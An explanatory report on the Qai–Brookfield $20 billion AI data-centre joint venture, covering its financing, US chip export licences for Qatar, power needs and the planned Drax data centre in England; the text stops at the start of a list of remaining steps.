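# The $20 billion AI infrastructure joint venture between Qatar's Qai and Brookfield

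## The announcement, the partners and the money

On 9 December 2025, Qai and Brookfield Asset Management (Brookfield) announced a plan for a joint venture that would invest $20 billion in data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) in Qatar and other countries. Qai is an AI company that belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the sovereign wealth fund that invests Qatar's state reserves. Brookfield is a New York firm that invests its clients' money in infrastructure, energy, property and credit. A joint venture is a business that two or more companies fund together, sharing control and returns. This one would supply compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips in data centres provide for training and running AI models.

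The plan is part of a worldwide boom in building AI infrastructure. Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture* cites Brookfield's estimate that this infrastructure will need about $7 trillion over ten years. Brookfield raises money to build it and so has an interest in a high number, but the consultancy McKinsey made a similar projection in April 2025, of $5.2 trillion for data centres alone by 2030. The Qatari venture is about 0.3% of Brookfield's estimate, but it is a big step for Qatar, which had invested in AI more slowly than the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

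### What the two companies announced

In its press release, Brookfield (2025) described a "strategic partnership to establish a $20 billion joint venture", but news outlets changed the verb. *Brookfield signs AI deal with Qatari company Qai* (2025), a Canadian Press story in BNN Bloomberg, reported that the companies had signed a deal to form a venture, and Middle East AI News reported that they had already formed one. The companies' own wording is the most cautious. On 9 December they announced that they intended to set up a business, without claiming that it existed yet.

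In Qatar, both partners are to contribute capital and operating expertise and develop "fully integrated AI facilities". They named one, the Integrated Compute Center, which would widen access to high-performance compute in the region and help important sectors adopt AI. Brookfield did not explain what "integrated" means. It could mean a site with its own power supply, which would fit Brookfield's AI fund, since the fund invests in dedicated power as well as computing. It could also mean computing bundled with software, which would fit Qai's plan to offer customers software tools along with the machines.

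The partners used weaker wording about other countries, saying they "will explore opportunities" to develop and construct AI infrastructure in "select international markets", which they did not name. The first large foreign project, a data centre planned at Drax power station in England, came later. Since the $20 billion covers both Qatar and the international markets, the announcement does not show how much of it Qatar would receive.

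The Qatari government promised "strategic support" for investment in the skills and supply chain behind AI infrastructure, and for the adoption of AI across the country. This support could include anything from training courses to cheap land. A long-term government contract to buy compute would help the venture most, because lenders accept such contracts as security. Brookfield mentioned no such contract and did not say how much the support would be worth.

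Several other things are missing from the release:

- how much each partner pays, and how much of the $20 billion is equity (the owners' own money) and how much is debt
- the sites, and their capacity in megawatts (MW), the unit of electrical power in which the industry states a data centre's size
- the customers
- a schedule for construction

Without a capacity figure in megawatts, nobody outside the companies could divide cost by capacity, the usual quick check on a data-centre plan. The $20 billion might cover one large campus with its chips or several smaller buildings without them.

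Brookfield also did not say what sort of document lay behind the announcement, and the phrase "strategic partnership" does not show whether the agreement is binding. In September 2026 QIA, the sovereign wealth fund, announced another partnership of the same size, with J.P. Morgan Asset Management. According to QIA's *Newsroom*, that partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two sides intend but usually does not bind them to spend anything. The Qai agreement may be firmer. A final investment decision, which binds the partners to spend the money on a particular project, would be a clear sign of that, but the release does not contain one.

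The announcement ends with Brookfield's standard legal notice on forward-looking statements, which covers the expected effects of the partnership with Qai. Listed companies routinely attach such notices, so this one is not a sign of private doubts. Under the notice, Brookfield accepts no duty to update the public if the plans change, except where the law requires it.

### Qai, its owner and Brookfield

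Brookfield's partner in the venture is Qai, a subsidiary of QIA, not QIA itself. The state set up QIA in 2005, and the fund holds about $524 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In the press release, QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Saif Al-Sowaidi, spoke of a long-term partnership with Brookfield. The full $20 billion would be less than 4% of the fund, so Qatar can afford its part. But a subsidiary's promises do not automatically bind its parent, and the announcement includes no guarantee from QIA.

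Qatar's government announced Qai's launch on Monday 8 December 2025 (Qatar News Agency, *Qai Chairman to QNA*), one day before the joint venture was announced. According to the Government Communications Office's *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, the company will develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure and systems in Qatar and abroad, and will give customers access to high-performance computing and "a connected suite of tools". At the time, Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches national AI company under QIA* noted that the government had given few details, and that the company's structure and the full scope of its mandate were unclear. Such a new company is unlikely to have brought much experience of building data centres. Its chairman more or less conceded this in the press release when he spoke of "leveraging Brookfield's expertise" in critical infrastructure.

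That chairman is Abdulla Al-Misnad, who heads the executive office of Qatar's prime minister, sits on QIA's advisory board and is a director of Doha Venture Capital. His position places Qai very close to the centre of government. The state owns Qai through QIA and has promised to support the venture. Its ministries are also likely customers, since the government lists public bodies among those Qai will serve. The state's involvement should make permits and power connections easier to get. It also makes commercial demand harder to judge from outside, because a contract from a Qatari ministry would show what the government wants but little about what the market would pay.

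Qai does not plan to build its own large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), unlike G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, the national AI companies to which PYMNTS compares it. Al-Misnad said that Qai would instead evaluate existing models and bring them to market. He also said it would work with newer technologies such as autonomous agents, to prepare for abilities that he expected to mature within one to three years. Qatar has an Arabic-focused model, Fanar, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute launched in December 2024 after training it on 1.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text), about 40% of them Arabic.

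The decision means that Qai will probably need less compute for itself than a company that trains large models, since training can fill a data centre for months. The Integrated Compute Center will therefore depend more on outside customers, such as ministries, Qatari firms or foreign AI companies that rent capacity. Neither partner discussed this consequence, and the announcement named no customers, which is a larger gap than it would be for a company with its own models to train.

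Qai describes nearly everything it offers as "trusted". Al-Misnad said users should have the tools they need to deploy AI and "feel that they trust what AI is doing". The government's launch statement adds that AI should serve people and fit the needs and values of those who use it. These aims are reasonable, but they come without a test or an outside auditor, so nobody can yet check whether a given Qai system is "trusted" in the company's sense. The word may also be meant to reassure US officials, who have worried that chips sold to the Gulf could end up in China. Qatar needs export licences, which are the US government's permission to ship controlled goods such as advanced AI chips to another country.

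Brookfield, the experienced partner, manages more than $1 trillion across infrastructure, renewable power, private equity, property and credit for pension plans, endowments, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and private investors. Its chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the venture the firm's first AI infrastructure investment in the Middle East. Brookfield mainly invests clients' money, so its share of the $20 billion would come mostly from other institutions, through a fund.

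### The path of the money

That fund is the Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF). According to the press release, Brookfield and its partners "plan to invest in this venture" through BAIIF, and Qai will contribute capital. The companies have not described the remaining steps, but infrastructure funds tend to work in similar ways. If BAIIF does too, the money would move as follows.

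1. Investors commit equity to BAIIF. A commitment is a binding promise to pay when the manager asks, so most of the cash stays with the investors until there is something to buy.
2. Brookfield, as manager, selects a project and calls in part of the promised money. BAIIF puts it into the joint venture as equity. Qai does the same on its side, presumably with money from QIA.
3. Co-investors may join for a single project. These are often large institutions that already have money in the fund and want a bigger stake in one particular asset.
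4. Lenders supply the rest, usually project by project. Before they lend they want to see who will pay the bills, which is why developers look early for an anchor tenant, a first large customer whose long-term contract lets a data centre be financed.

Once a data centre is running, its customers' payments cover the operating costs first, then interest and repayments to the lenders. The owners receive what is left.

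BAIIF was only weeks old when it became part of the Qatari plan. Brookfield launched it in November 2025 with a target of $10 billion in equity, and by the end of that year Middle East AI News put its initial commitments at $5 billion. The named partners were the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Kuwait Investment Authority, a Gulf sovereign wealth fund. NVIDIA is a little unusual as a partner in an infrastructure fund because it sells the chips used in such data centres and could earn money from the same project as both investor and supplier. The fund is at the centre of a larger Brookfield programme that "aims to mobilize up to $100 billion of total investment". Brookfield calls the partnership with Qai a cornerstone of that programme, and at face value the $20 billion venture would make up a fifth of it.

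BAIIF cannot be the main source of the $20 billion. The venture is twice the size of the fund's entire target and four times its first commitments, and the fund has other projects to pay for around the world. Most of the money has to come from elsewhere, and the largest source in projects like these is normally debt.

For example, suppose the venture eventually builds $20 billion worth of facilities, and Qai and the Brookfield side each supply half of the equity. This split and the borrowing ratios below are illustrative and do not come from the companies.

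| Share of the $20 billion that is debt | Lenders supply | Total equity | Qai's half | Brookfield side's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 70% | $14 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 80% | $16 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

With 70% debt, the Brookfield side would contribute $3 billion. If co-investors covered $1 billion of that, BAIIF would pay in $2 billion, a tenth of the $20 billion headline figure. The proportion is the same in the wider programme, which has a $10 billion fund and aims for $100 billion.

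Borrowing lets the owners build more, but it also magnifies their losses. In the same case, if the finished facilities were worth 10% less than they cost, the $2 billion loss would fall on the owners first and wipe out a third of their $6 billion. At an interest rate of 6%, the lenders would be owed $840 million a year whether or not anyone rented the machines. Chips add to the risk because they go out of date much faster than buildings, which is one more reason lenders insist on long contracts with financially sound customers.

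The $20 billion is therefore probably the total value of what the venture might build, including borrowed money. Brookfield has not said whether the figure includes debt, and in principle QIA is rich enough to let Qai pay far more than half. But the size of BAIIF and the phrase "total investment" in the description of the wider programme both strongly suggest that debt is included. If so, the two partners could each invest a few billion dollars of their own cash, in stages, as projects reach a final investment decision.

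### From the Doha office to the German memorandum

Brookfield's relationship with Qatar has grown since December 2025, though not always in ways that concern AI. On 25 October 2026 Brookfield announced an office in Doha. Its work centres on the firm's global credit business, including the debt investor Oaktree, according to Al-Sharq's *بروكفيلد تفتتح مكتبا في الدوحة لتعزيز حضور منصتها العالمية للائتمان* (2026). The Bloomberg story in La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026) described the office as building on the partnership with Qai. Both descriptions can be true, because credit specialists in Doha could one day help arrange loans for data centres. But lending is a large business in its own right, and Brookfield would have reasons to be there without Qai. Global Infrastructure Partners, owned by the rival asset manager BlackRock, has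 also opened a Doha office, after QIA hinted that it would return to large deals.

*Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局* (簡, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign wire reports, described the joint venture's $20 billion as money the partners plan to invest. The article ends by listing what to watch, namely which specific projects the partners choose, when they deploy capital, how they structure the financing and what timetable they follow. Nearly all of these questions had been open since the announcement more than ten months earlier. According to the same article, Brookfield also manages about $20 billion in assets in the Gulf Cooperation Council states. These are existing holdings in private equity, property, credit and infrastructure, and the match with the size of the Qai venture is a coincidence.

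Qatar's circumstances had also changed in the meantime. In March 2026 an attack on the port of Ras Laffan knocked out about 17% of the country's liquefied natural gas export capacity, and repairs were likely to take three years. In October shipments were still below their pre-war level. Gas funds much of Qatar's government spending. A fund of QIA's size can absorb such a loss and still support Qai, but lenders and co-investors will now want terms that reflect the risk of building expensive facilities in the country.

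In November, QIA and Brookfield Corporation, the parent group of Brookfield, signed a memorandum of understanding to explore investments in critical industries. This agreement is separate from the AI venture. A photograph in The Peninsula's *QIA, Brookfield Corporation announce initiative to explore investments in critical industries* (2026) shows Al-Sowaidi and Flatt at the signing. The industries are in Germany, and the two sides set a combined target of €15 billion, according to 东方财富网's *卡塔尔投资局与布鲁克菲尔德签署谅解备忘录* (2026), a news flash on a Chinese financial portal.

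Accounts of that sum differ somewhat. The joint declaration that Qatar and Germany issued at the end of the emir's visit to Berlin assigns €15 billion to QIA alone, to be spent over five years with a focus on critical industries and defence. The summary of it in Gulf Times' *Qatar, Germany joint declaration deepens security, investment ties* (2026) does not mention Brookfield Corporation. The two accounts probably describe the same money, but if so, how much Brookfield would supply is unclear. Dobler (2026), in *Katar und Brookfield planen 15 Milliarden Euro für Deutschlands Rüstung*, pointed out that the plan does not name targets, divide the money or set a timetable.

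The one mention of AI in this context came from Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who said the Qatari money would strengthen both countries in technologies such as AI and semiconductors, as dpa reported in *Qatar to invest 15 billion euros in Germany* (2026). His remark does not make Germany one of the "select international markets" in the December 2025 announcement. The memorandum has different signatories, with QIA in place of Qai and Brookfield Corporation in place of Brookfield, and its €15 billion is separate from the venture's $20 billion.

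## What is being built in Qatar, and with which chips

The Integrated Compute Center is the only facility in Qatar that Qai and Brookfield have named, and a year after the announcement they have not published its location. Qai has begun installing AI chips in another company's data centre in Doha. In November 2026 the US government agreed to let up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar, far more than that data centre could power.

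### The Integrated Compute Center and the projects around it

Brookfield's December 2025 press release has only one sentence on the Center and does not include its site, capacity, contractor, power supply or opening date. These details are also missing from the 2026 statements of the Qatari data-centre operator MEEZA, the US Commerce Department's November announcement on chips for Qatar, and Gulf Times' reports on Qai's hosting deal and the US–Qatar talks.

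The project may still be progressing, since developers often secure land and power before announcing anything. But a large data centre close to construction usually produces public evidence, such as a contractor's announcement or a bank loan, and much smaller projects in Qatar have done so.

MEEZA, the clearest case, had 14 MW of capacity in early 2026 and was building a 24 MW campus at Um Garn, with the first 6 MW due by the end of 2027, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Meeza to quadruple Qatar data centre capacity to 50MW+ by 2030* (2026). Design work was nearly complete on another 16 MW at the Qatar Science and Technology Park. In its company news, MEEZA (2026) announced a Sharia-compliant financing facility of QAR 1.6 billion (about $440 million) from Dukhan Bank to help pay for three new data centres totalling about 44 MW. Gulf Times' *Estithmar Holding Q.P.S.C Announces Elegancia C&I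 Awarded Contract* (2026) reported a contract worth more than $137 million for the complete delivery of a new MEEZA data centre.

Syntys, the data-centre arm of the telecoms company Ooredoo, also broke ground on a 20 MW site in November, according to MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026). It sells AI cloud services too, backed by a $1 billion investment, according to Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region*.

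| Project in Qatar | Capacity | Latest published status | Published link to the joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Compute Center | Not published | Announced December 2025 | The venture's own project |
| Qai's chips at MEEZA | Not published | Installation under way, October 2026 | None |
| MEEZA's existing data centres | 18 MW | Operating | None |
| MEEZA, Um Garn | 24 MW | Under construction | None |
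| MEEZA, Science and Technology Park | 16 MW | Final design, early 2026 | None |
| Syntys | 20 MW | Ground broken, November 2026 | None |

The joint venture's budget suggests a much larger project than the Um Garn campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates the capital cost of a 1,000 MW AI site in Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, $20 billion would pay for about 530 MW. Even if only a quarter of that were in Qatar, it would be several times the campus's capacity.

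### Qai's first chips, in MEEZA's data centres

Qai is placing graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, in one of MEEZA's existing data centres in Doha without waiting for the Center. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported the deal on 4 October. MEEZA lists it among its third-quarter achievements, so the two companies probably reached it by the end of September.

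Under the agreement, Qai provides the chips, while MEEZA provides the building, the power and services such as monitoring and maintenance. Qai then offers the compute to businesses that want to keep their data in Qatar, under Qatari law. Renting space is a sensible start for a company less than a year old, because it can serve customers without first building anything.

The companies called this an "initial deployment" and did not give its size, the number or model of the chips, or when the service would start. They promised the latest generation of GPUs, but Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah Al-Kuwari, thanked MEEZA for letting Qai install "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure". This suggests that the building limited the choice of chips. The newest AI systems use so much power per rack that they need liquid cooling, which many older data centres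 lack.

Neither Qai nor MEEZA mentioned Brookfield, BAIIF or the joint venture. For now, the deployment looks like Qai's own project and is not evidence that investment of the $20 billion has begun. Qai could later move the chips into the venture or count them towards its contribution.

There is also no good reason to think Qai is the unnamed customer in MEEZA's larger contracts. In June 2026 MEEZA handed over 4 MW to a "hyperscaler", a very large cloud company. In the third quarter it leased out another 8 MW for more than QAR 1 billion ($275 million), its biggest contract so far. A lease of 3.6 MW for QAR 444 million followed on 2 December, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. MEEZA described the customer for the 8 MW as a global hyperscaler and one of the world's fastest-growing cloud providers, which does not fit Qai.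 It also reported the Qai deal separately in the same results.

Qai also formed a research partnership with Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2026) in Doha to test AI projects and bring them to market. The partnership may eventually produce users for Qai's machines, but it does not add computing capacity.

### Why Qatar needs American permission

American companies, mostly NVIDIA, design the leading AI chips, and the US government controls where the chips may go, even when they are made in Taiwan. It does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and possible military uses, according to a House Republican Policy Committee paper on US relations with Saudi Arabia.

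The seller applies for an export licence to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, identifying the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The bureau can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The US first required such licences for advanced AI chips going to China in 2022, and a year later extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reports that US officials blocked major shipments to the region until 2025 because they worried about chips reaching China.

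This makes the licence as important to the joint venture as the land or the loan. An AI data centre is of little use without chips, so before lenders pay for the building, they will want to know that the joint venture can legally import them.

The rules also change often. In July 2026 Washington loosened its controls for the United Arab Emirates (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). In November it tightened them for some destinations, with a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five additional countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described that rule one week before the Qatari agreement. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so its owners have to plan for the possibility that the rules will change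 before they repay their loans.

Qatar had worked to present itself as a safe destination. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure technology supply chains. Qatar News Agency linked this move to the country's hopes of becoming a regional AI hub.

### The chip agreement of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" with Qatar's government. According to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department has agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate.

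All three numbers are maximums. The department has promised to approve exports, but buyers still have to order the chips, pay for them and find somewhere to install them. Morningstar called the agreement an "order", which goes further than the department did. The department did not say whether it had already issued any licences.

The two accounts also differ on whether American companies would own the data centres that receive the 200,000 chips, as Morningstar wrote, or operate them, as the department wrote. A building owned by Brookfield and Qai's joint venture might not qualify if American ownership is required, but if American operation is enough, the venture could perhaps lease the building to an American cloud company, which would bring its own chips. Such a company would be an excellent anchor tenant because it would solve the problems of both demand and chip supply. The department's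 wording is the better guide, but the department did not define "operated", name any of the companies or mention Brookfield.

Qai could also put some of its own 100,000 chips in the Integrated Compute Center. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion for all 300,000 chips, the average is about $67,000 per chip, probably including part of the cost of its server. Qai's full allotment would then cost at least $6.7 billion, a third of the joint venture's announced $20 billion.

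The security conditions cover three things:

- **Physical access**, meaning who can enter the data centre and handle the hardware. This is the main protection against someone removing chips and reselling them.
- **Remote access**, meaning who can use the chips over a network. A Chinese company could otherwise rent the machines in Doha without a single chip leaving Qatar.
- **"Know Your Customer" checks**, under which the operator has to establish who its customers are before it serves them.

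The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The department's rules cover the right subjects, but it has published only the headings. The details will directly affect Qai's business, because it intends to sell compute to others and will have to turn some customers away. Qai could lose revenue if the rules are too strict, or future licences if they are too lax.

The department announced no new Qatari investment in return for the chips. It referred instead to the economic partnership that President Trump agreed with Qatar on his May 2025 visit, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or more, including direct investment in the United States. Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026) valued the economic deals announced on that visit at $240 billion. Both figures are for deals made before the chip agreement, so neither can be its price.

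Qatar and the United States held their annual strategic dialogue in Washington on the day of the chip announcement, and discussed how to promote Qatari investment in the United States, including through QIA. On the sidelines they signed an agreement on AI and a memorandum on critical minerals, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026). The AI agreement is meant to ease access to advanced technology and encourage investment in both directions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). It is unclear from the department's announcement whether the AI agreement is the diplomatic side of the chip agreement or a separate document.

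The department has also not published the text of the chip agreement, the models it covers, a year-by-year schedule or the penalties for a breach. The models matter because 100,000 of the newest chips can do several times the work of 100,000 from a few years ago.

It is also unclear whether the chips at MEEZA count towards the 100,000. Qai announced that deployment seven weeks before the agreement, so if those chips need a licence, Qai must either have obtained one earlier or still have been waiting for it.

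If work on the Center began in early 2027 and took two years, it would open in early 2029, just after the agreement's end date. Qai would then have to import its chips before the building was ready, house them elsewhere or negotiate an extension.

### From chips to megawatts

Nobody has published the model of Qai's 100,000 chips, so a rough estimate of the electricity they would need should use a low and a high figure for the power each chip draws.

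The low figure comes from the Abu Dhabi site, where Epoch AI expects 1,000 MW to run the equivalent of about 2.02 million NVIDIA H100s, a chip from 2022. That is 0.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. The power per physical chip is higher, because one modern chip has the computing power of several H100s. The high figure comes from NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 newer chips and draws about 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per chip.

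Neither figure includes the power needed to cool the building. Engineers account for this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Hot weather makes cooling more expensive. The average PUE is 1.79 in the Middle East and 1.56 worldwide, according to figures from the bank Emirates NBD in GDN Online.

| | At 0.5 kW per chip | At 1.67 kW per chip |
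|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, computing equipment only | 50 MW | 167 MW |
| 100,000 chips, with cooling (× 1.79) | 90 MW | 300 MW |
| 300,000 chips, computing equipment only | 150 MW | 500 MW |
| 300,000 chips, with cooling (× 1.79) | 270 MW | 900 MW |

Including cooling, Qai's chips would therefore need roughly 90 to 300 MW, and the upper end is more realistic if Qai buys current models. An efficient new building would use less power for cooling than the regional average, which might reduce the 300 MW to a little over 200 MW.

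MEEZA's 14 MW in early 2026 covered only computing equipment, so it should be compared with the first row of the table. Qai's full allotment would need between 3.6 and 12 times as much. MEEZA has since grown to 18 MW, but even if Qai used all of it, that would power only about 11,000 chips at the high figure for power per chip. MEEZA's planned expansion to more than 60 MW would not be enough for the full allotment either, unless the chips used unusually little power. Qai can start in MEEZA's buildings, but it cannot use most of its allotment without a large new data centre, either the Integrated Compute Center or another one.

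Qatar as a whole could probably generate enough power. Its power stations, nearly all of which burn gas, have a capacity of roughly 10 gigawatts (GW), or 10,000 MW. Qai's chips would use up to 3% of that, and all 300,000 chips would use up to 9%. Supplying them would be hardest in summer, when air conditioning already pushes national demand to its peak and data centres need the most cooling.

Fuel is a smaller concern. A power station that is 50% efficient, supplying 300 MW all year, would burn gas equivalent to about 0.4 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas. Before the attack on Ras Laffan, Qatar could export about 77 million tonnes a year. Qatar's power stations also do not need liquefied gas, which is what the damaged plants produce.

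Delivering that much power to one place is harder. A 300 MW site needs its own high-voltage connection or a dedicated power station, and either can take years. BAIIF can invest in dedicated power, so the venture could in principle build its own supply, but the partners have not announced a plan to.

Cheap electricity is Qatar's main attraction as a location. Power makes up about 40% of a data centre's operating costs worldwide, according to MEEZA's figures in MEA Tech Watch, and low prices help offset the cost of cooling. One analyst told GDN Online that Qatar could become a market of 1.5 to 2 GW by 2030 if it keeps power cheap and builds faster. That looks optimistic, because MEEZA's existing and planned data centres and the new Syntys site total about 80 MW. Reaching even 1.5 GW would take many more projects, most of which would have to start soon.

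## The first large project abroad: a data centre at Drax power station in England

On 3 November 2026 the British power company Drax announced a plan to develop an AI data centre beside its power station in North Yorkshire. Its partners are Brookfield and Radiant, an AI infrastructure company Brookfield created, and the money is to come through Brookfield's joint venture with Qai. The power station, Britain's largest, used to burn coal. It now burns wood pellets, which is why environmental groups oppose the data centre.

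The site could eventually have more than 1 GW of capacity, according to Drax's stock market statement, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*. Brookfield estimates that the total investment could exceed £20 billion. Drax also gave a budget and an opening date for the first phase, which Brookfield and Qai have never done for the Integrated Compute Center in Qatar.

### What each partner supplies

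Drax put Qai in the headline of its press release, but the opening sentence names only Drax, Brookfield and Radiant as partners, probably because Qai's role is to invest through the joint venture (Biomass Magazine's *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership* carried both the headline and the sentence). MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) describes the venture as the provider of capital. In Doha, The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) called the project "a major initiative" under the venture. The project is therefore explicitly linked to the venture, unlike Qai's chips at MEEZA.

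Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026) describes how the partners divide the work. Drax supplies the land, connects the site to power and handles planning. Radiant designs the data centre and finds its customers. Brookfield and Qai bring capital and operating experience.

Investment firms usually own data-centre buildings and leave the computing to their tenants, but Brookfield set up Radiant, the newest of these companies, to lease the chips inside directly to AI developers. Kruppa's *Brookfield to Start Cloud Business to Lower Cost of AI* reported that Brookfield tied the business to BAIIF. In February 2026 Radiant merged with Ori Industries, a London cloud company that brought the software for running AI infrastructure (Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale*, 2026). Radiant also plans "sovereign"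 clouds, which keep data inside the customer's own country, and contracts that lock in rental payments (Private Equity Wire's *Brookfield acquires Ori to launch AI chip leasing venture*).

Brookfield would therefore both help finance the data centre and, through Radiant, the company it created, fill it. If Radiant signed the lease, the building would have a tenant, but nobody outside the partnership would have promised to pay for the compute. Radiant was valued at $1.3 billion in February (Reuters, *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger*, 2026). The first phase at Drax would cost more than twice that, so a lease from Radiant alone would probably not satisfy lenders.

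Drax appears to be the only foreign project the partners have named. Brookfield announced large AI investment plans in France and Sweden during 2025, but both came before the venture with Qai and are not part of it.

### The three phases

| Phase | Capacity | Power supply | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Up to 100 MW | The national grid | From the first quarter of 2028 |
| Two | Another 500 MW | Drax's own generators | 2028 to 2031 |
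| Three | Not specified; more than 400 MW would take the site past 1 GW | Drax's own generators | After 2031 |

In phase one, the data centre would buy power from the grid like any other very large customer, with Drax managing its supply. This keeps the first phase separate from the government's decision on Drax's subsidy contract and, at least formally, from the dispute over burning wood for power.

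Phase two would be "behind the meter", meaning that electricity would go from Drax's generators to the data centre without crossing the public grid. The data centre would buy it under a long-term contract, giving Drax a steady customer, and could avoid some grid charges. *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026) gives 500 MW as the site's total by 2031, but Drax described the 500 MW as an addition to the first 100 MW, which would bring the total to 600 MW.

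Drax first talked about a data centre in November 2024, before the partnership existed, and an earlier version of the plan said that 100 MW could be running by 2027 (Electrical Review's *Drax plans to co-locate biomass plant with 100MW data centre*). Drax also backed a local bid for a 1.2 GW data centre under the government's AI Growth Zone programme, which offers public support to large AI sites. *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026) revealed on 7 October that the government had turned the bid down. The reported reasons were the lack of a convincing plan for the power supply, environmental problems and doubtful benefits for the local economy, according to *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД* (2026) on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

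The decision denied the project special support but did not forbid it. Drax said it had never relied on that bid alone and would go ahead with a 100 MW data centre on grid power. Less than a month later, it presented the same 100 MW as the first phase of a site about as large as the one in the failed bid. The first phase is better developed than the other two, which still face the questions that led to the bid's rejection.

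Even phase one has a tight schedule. As of early December 2026, less than 16 months remain until the end of the first quarter of 2028. In that time Drax has to get planning permission, Radiant has to sign customers, and the data centre has to be built. A delay of a year or more would not be surprising.

### Why the grid connection is valuable

A new data centre in Britain can wait years for a connection to the high-voltage grid. Nexithon Technologies reports that more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity is in the queue, although the government says the country needs only about 6 GW of AI-capable capacity by 2030. Much of the queue is probably speculative. The consultancy Barbour ABI counted only about 14 GW of actual data-centre projects in September, according to ServerNews. But serious developers still have to wait behind the speculative applications.

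A project can lose its main customer over the delays. Sean cites reports from October that Microsoft had pulled out as anchor tenant of a data centre near London because the grid connection was late.

Drax has about 4 GW of grid access and is next to one of the country's largest substations. Its working generators can produce 2.6 GW, so about 1.4 GW of the connection is spare even when they all run at full power. The estate also has more than 1,000 acres of land and cooling systems. A developer building on an empty field would have to obtain the grid connection and cooling systems separately.

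Drax got its grid connection to export electricity, and the right to export 4 GW does not automatically include the right to import the same amount. The grid operator has to check that the surrounding network can carry power to the site, especially on winter evenings when demand is high. A first phase of 100 MW is small compared with the connection, which should help, but the grid operator's approval is still one of the conditions.

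Drax also needs new income. The government will cut its support, now about £2 million a day, by about half from April 2027. Sean calculates that Drax will lose roughly £365 million a year. Rent from a data centre could replace part of that, and a long-term electricity contract could replace more. Drax's shares rose by almost 9% on the day of the announcement.

### What the money would buy

Phase one would cost £2.5 billion for up to 100 MW, or £25 million per MW. At the exchange rate reported at the time (£20 billion to $26.8 billion), that is about $33.5 million per MW. The joint venture's $20 billion would buy roughly 600 MW at this price, slightly more than the 530 MW implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for the Abu Dhabi site.

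*Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brookfield's £20 billion estimate for the full project includes chips. The companies were less clear about whether the £2.5 billion does. Sean infers that it does because the total includes them, and the price of $33.5 million per MW supports this. A data-centre building with its power and cooling equipment usually costs well under half that much, while the Abu Dhabi estimate, which covers a complete AI site, comes to $37.9 million per MW. The £2.5 billion therefore almost certainly includes most or all of the chips.

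In dollars, phase one comes to about $3.35 billion, a sixth of the joint venture's $20 billion. The full project, at $26.8 billion or more, would exceed the venture's total even if the venture spent nothing in Qatar.

The first two phases would use up most of the $20 billion. If phase two cost as much per MW as phase one, their combined 600 MW would cost about $20.1 billion. Phase two may be cheaper, because the £17.5 billion left after phase one would have to pay for at least 900 MW, or about $26 million per MW. At that price the first two phases would cost around $16.4 billion, leaving less than $4 billion for the Integrated Compute Center and everything else. So the venture will have to grow, bring in other investors at Drax or leave part of the plan unbuilt. Customers could also bring their own chips, which would cut the cost considerably.

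The partners have not published Qai's share. Under the illustrative terms used earlier for the whole venture (70% debt, with the equity split equally), Qai would pay about $500 million towards phase one. The real figure could be much higher or lower.

### What must still happen

Drax said it had signed a partnership, which is firmer than the December 2025 plan to establish a joint venture. But the partners still have to negotiate the commercial agreements for phase one, so nobody is yet bound to build anything. The remaining steps are:

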